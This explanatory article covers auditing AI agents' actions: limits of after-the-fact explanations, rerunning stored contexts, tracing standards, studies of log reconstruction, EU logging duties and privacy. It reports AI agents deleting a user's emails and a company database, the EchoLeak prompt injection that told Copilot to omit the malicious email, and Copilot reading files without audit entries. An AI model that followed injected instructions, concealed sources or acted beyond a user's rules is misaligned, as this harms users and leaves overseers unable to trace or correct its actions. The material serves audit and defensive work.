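If an assistant is asked after an incident why it changed an account, its answer may be correct, but it isn't evidence of what caused the earlier call. The answer is a new output, generated from a new context that contains the question and perhaps the complaint. In Summer Yue's case, a stored copy of the context from the moment OpenClaw began deleting emails could have shown whether compaction had removed her rule, which the agent's later answer couldn't show.

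The founder of PocketOS put the agent's written confession in the title of his post about the deleted database. The request log and the token's permissions explain far more about how the deletion was possible than the confession does.

An attacker may also influence the explanation. In the EchoLeak attack, the malicious email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. If such an email is still in the context when the clerk asks for an explanation, the model may leave it out again.

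Some models generate reasoning before they make a call. The application should keep any reasoning text it receives as part of the raw output, since it at least predates the action. It is still generated text, and the stated reason may not be the one that determined the call. Investigators can use an explanation as a lead, whether the model wrote it before or after the action. If the explanation mentions mail 5512, they can check whether that email was in the context and test what the model does without it.

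### Rerunning the model

To run that test, a developer sends the stored context to the same model again, with the tools disconnected so that nothing takes effect. Suppose the model proposes the change of account in 13 of 20 reruns with the full context, and in none of 20 reruns without mail 5512. This is good evidence that the email contributed to the call. A single rerun would have shown little, because the same context doesn't always produce the call.

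Rerunning a request may not produce the same output, even with a complete copy of the request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a common format for recording what software does, includes a field for the seed, a number that controls random choices. According to the field's description, using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely". The vendor may also have withdrawn the model.

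Data left on the vendor's server can also affect a model's decisions. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of seven families of open-weight models in which an application abandoned part of a conversation but the server kept the working data computed from that part. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover data changed a later decision, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the data fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions that keep such data between turns, and recommend recording the server's session and cache identifiers. If a vendor doesn't reveal them, the record should at least mark them as missing.

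### Files that Copilot read without an audit entry

In July 2025, an employee of Pistachio, a security training company, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the expected entry appearing in the customer's audit log. Normally, the log showed that Copilot had accessed the file for the user. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that the entry was missing if the user simply asked Copilot not to include a link to the file in its answer.

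An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read files without leaving the usual trace. It could also happen by accident. The finder noticed it while testing his own company's software and later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

The post doesn't explain the fault inside Copilot. But if a request about links can remove the log entry for a file access, the entry apparently depended on the form of the answer. If the code that fetches the file had also logged the access, the entry would have been made whatever the answer looked like.

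Pistachio's account is also the source for most of Microsoft's statements. According to the post, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told the finder that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, because customers didn't have to install anything. It said in a call on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the problem.

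Tony Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), posted on Microsoft's community forum on 22 August, reported that audit records now contained details of the SharePoint files Copilot had used. It described the fault as "some missing file data", which sounds narrower than the empty log in Pistachio's account. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that no direct harm was reported.

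Companies had reason to know about the flaw even if they didn't need to install a fix. A company that had relied on its log to investigate a departing employee would have had good reason to reopen the case, because the repair made new entries complete but the company still couldn't tell which old ones were missing.

### What tracing tools record by default

OpenTelemetry's format describes a run as a trace, a tree of timed steps called spans. One span might cover a call to the model and another the execution of a tool. Its conventions for generative AI give the fields common names, so that different monitoring products can read them. They cover much of the bank-change record, but not by default:

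| Part of the record | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|
| Model name, token counts, tool name, duration | Part of an ordinary trace |
| Instructions, context, raw output, tool arguments and results | Only if the developer switches them on |
| Trust labels, what compaction removed, how often an approval was used | No standard fields, according to Shah and Kathrotia |

With the default settings, a trace of the bank change would show that `update_bank_details` ran, but not for which supplier or with which account. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that prompts and tool arguments can contain sensitive data. Omitting them by default is sensible for developers who want to find slow calls, but an investigator needs them. Monitoring systems may also keep only a sample of traces to save money, but a company needs a record of every change of bank account.

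The conventions are still changing. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository, and its *Gen AI* page now marks the old definitions as moved. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway that exports such traces, advises teams to treat the fields they use as a versioned interface. Support varies between products. Copilot in Visual Studio Code produces full traces, while Claude Code exports metrics and log events, with traces in beta.

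The Agent Control Standard covers some of the missing events, such as gate decisions, but it too makes it optional to record the source of each piece of data.

### Tests of whether logs allow reconstruction

Shah and Kathrotia measured how much a fuller record helps. They built software that records every point at which data enters or leaves an agent's context, memory or surroundings. They then produced 240 runs and put a fault into half of them, such as a false source in a document, a user's restriction lost in compaction, or an approval used twice. The test was whether software could find the exact step that caused each failure by working backwards through the log:

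| Log | Causes located in 120 faulty runs |
|---|---|
| Trace in the style of OpenTelemetry | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full record | 98.3% |
| Full record without links between data and sources | 48.3% |
| Full record without approvals and server identifiers | 65.0% |
| Full record without changes made by summarising | 83.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia both chose the faults and designed a record with fields for them, so 98.3% is probably close to the best case. The last three rows are more useful to a developer deciding what to add first. Removing the links between data and sources hurt the results most, which fits the bank-change example, where the link to action 6630 exposed the false phone number. The extra recording added little time or storage. Most entries took about 12 to 22 microseconds, and a thousand of them needed about half a megabyte, not counting the stored texts.

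Kekatos and colleagues examined the recordings that come with security benchmarks. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs contained an explicit approval, and none of the three attack collections they studied had real timestamps. A rule such as "no payment without an approval in the last 24 hours" therefore can't be checked on any of them.

An approval field in a log is useful only if the product has a step at which someone can approve an action. AgentDojo's users give one instruction at the start and never get a chance to approve anything, so better log-reading software wouldn't have found any approvals. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks whose rules require confirmation, users gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

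They also measured the effect of checking the payee's identity. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that flagged every transfer without a prior approval caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. When the rule flagged only transfers to payees that hadn't appeared before, the figures fell to 70% and 24%. Both false-alarm rates are rough, because there were only 25 harmless runs. Even the narrower rule flags too many harmless runs to block payments by itself, but an auditor could use it to decide which payments to examine first.

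Even a complete log takes time to read, and *LEDGER* (2026) notes that reconstructing a run takes more work as the run gets longer and more complex. Its software runs alongside an agent and links each conclusion to the actions and source records behind it, so a reviewer can start from the conclusion instead of reading everything in order.

Little can replace a missing log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in the text each agent generates. With all the agents' names removed from the output, the method attributed text to the right agent 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method requires the marks to be in place beforehand, and it can't show whether an action complied with a policy.

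### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires some logging. Janssen identifies four relevant articles. Article 12 covers the automatic recording of events by high-risk AI systems, and Article 14 covers human oversight, including people's ability to understand a system, intervene and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to monitor them and keep logs, and Article 72 covers monitoring after a system reaches the market.

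A company therefore first has to determine whether its feature is part of a high-risk system. The feature's ability to move money isn't enough to decide this. Janssen calls the application dates "perishable" and advises checking the EU's Official Journal for both the enacted dates and any proposed deferrals. The company should also check there how long it has to keep its logs.

Janssen argues that a plain action log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight, though he doesn't claim that the Act requires any particular format. He has proposed testing his argument by giving three groups of experts different kinds of log and asking them all the same questions. His July report contains the plan but no results.

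### Full records and privacy

A log that can explain every action contains much of the company's most sensitive data, and anyone who steals the log gets all of it in one place. The bank-change record refers to two suppliers' emails, and a full copy of the context might also include a colleague's sick note that happened to be in the inbox.

OpenTelemetry recommends that live applications store such content separately and put only references in the trace. Developers looking for slow calls can then read the trace without access to the emails. Shah and Kathrotia add keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, which are fingerprints that nobody can compute without a secret key. An ordinary hash protects an account number poorly, because a thief can hash many possible numbers and look for a match. With a keyed hash, an investigator who has the key can check whether two actions used the same account, but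 someone who steals only the log can't.

If the company deletes mail 5512 and keeps only its hash, it can still check whether a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but it can't use the hash to reconstruct the email or rerun the model with the original context. Removing personal details before storage has a similar drawback, since a deleted name or number may be what explains the action.

The company can reduce the conflict by keeping some records longer than others. It could delete the context of an ordinary summary after a few weeks and keep the context of a bank change for at least as long as a fraud might take to discover. But Shah and Kathrotia point out that the source of a note in the assistant's memory has to remain available for as long as the note does, or the company can't trace later actions back to that source. If the company has to delete the source email sooner, it should delete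 the note as well, or at least stop the assistant from using the note for payments.
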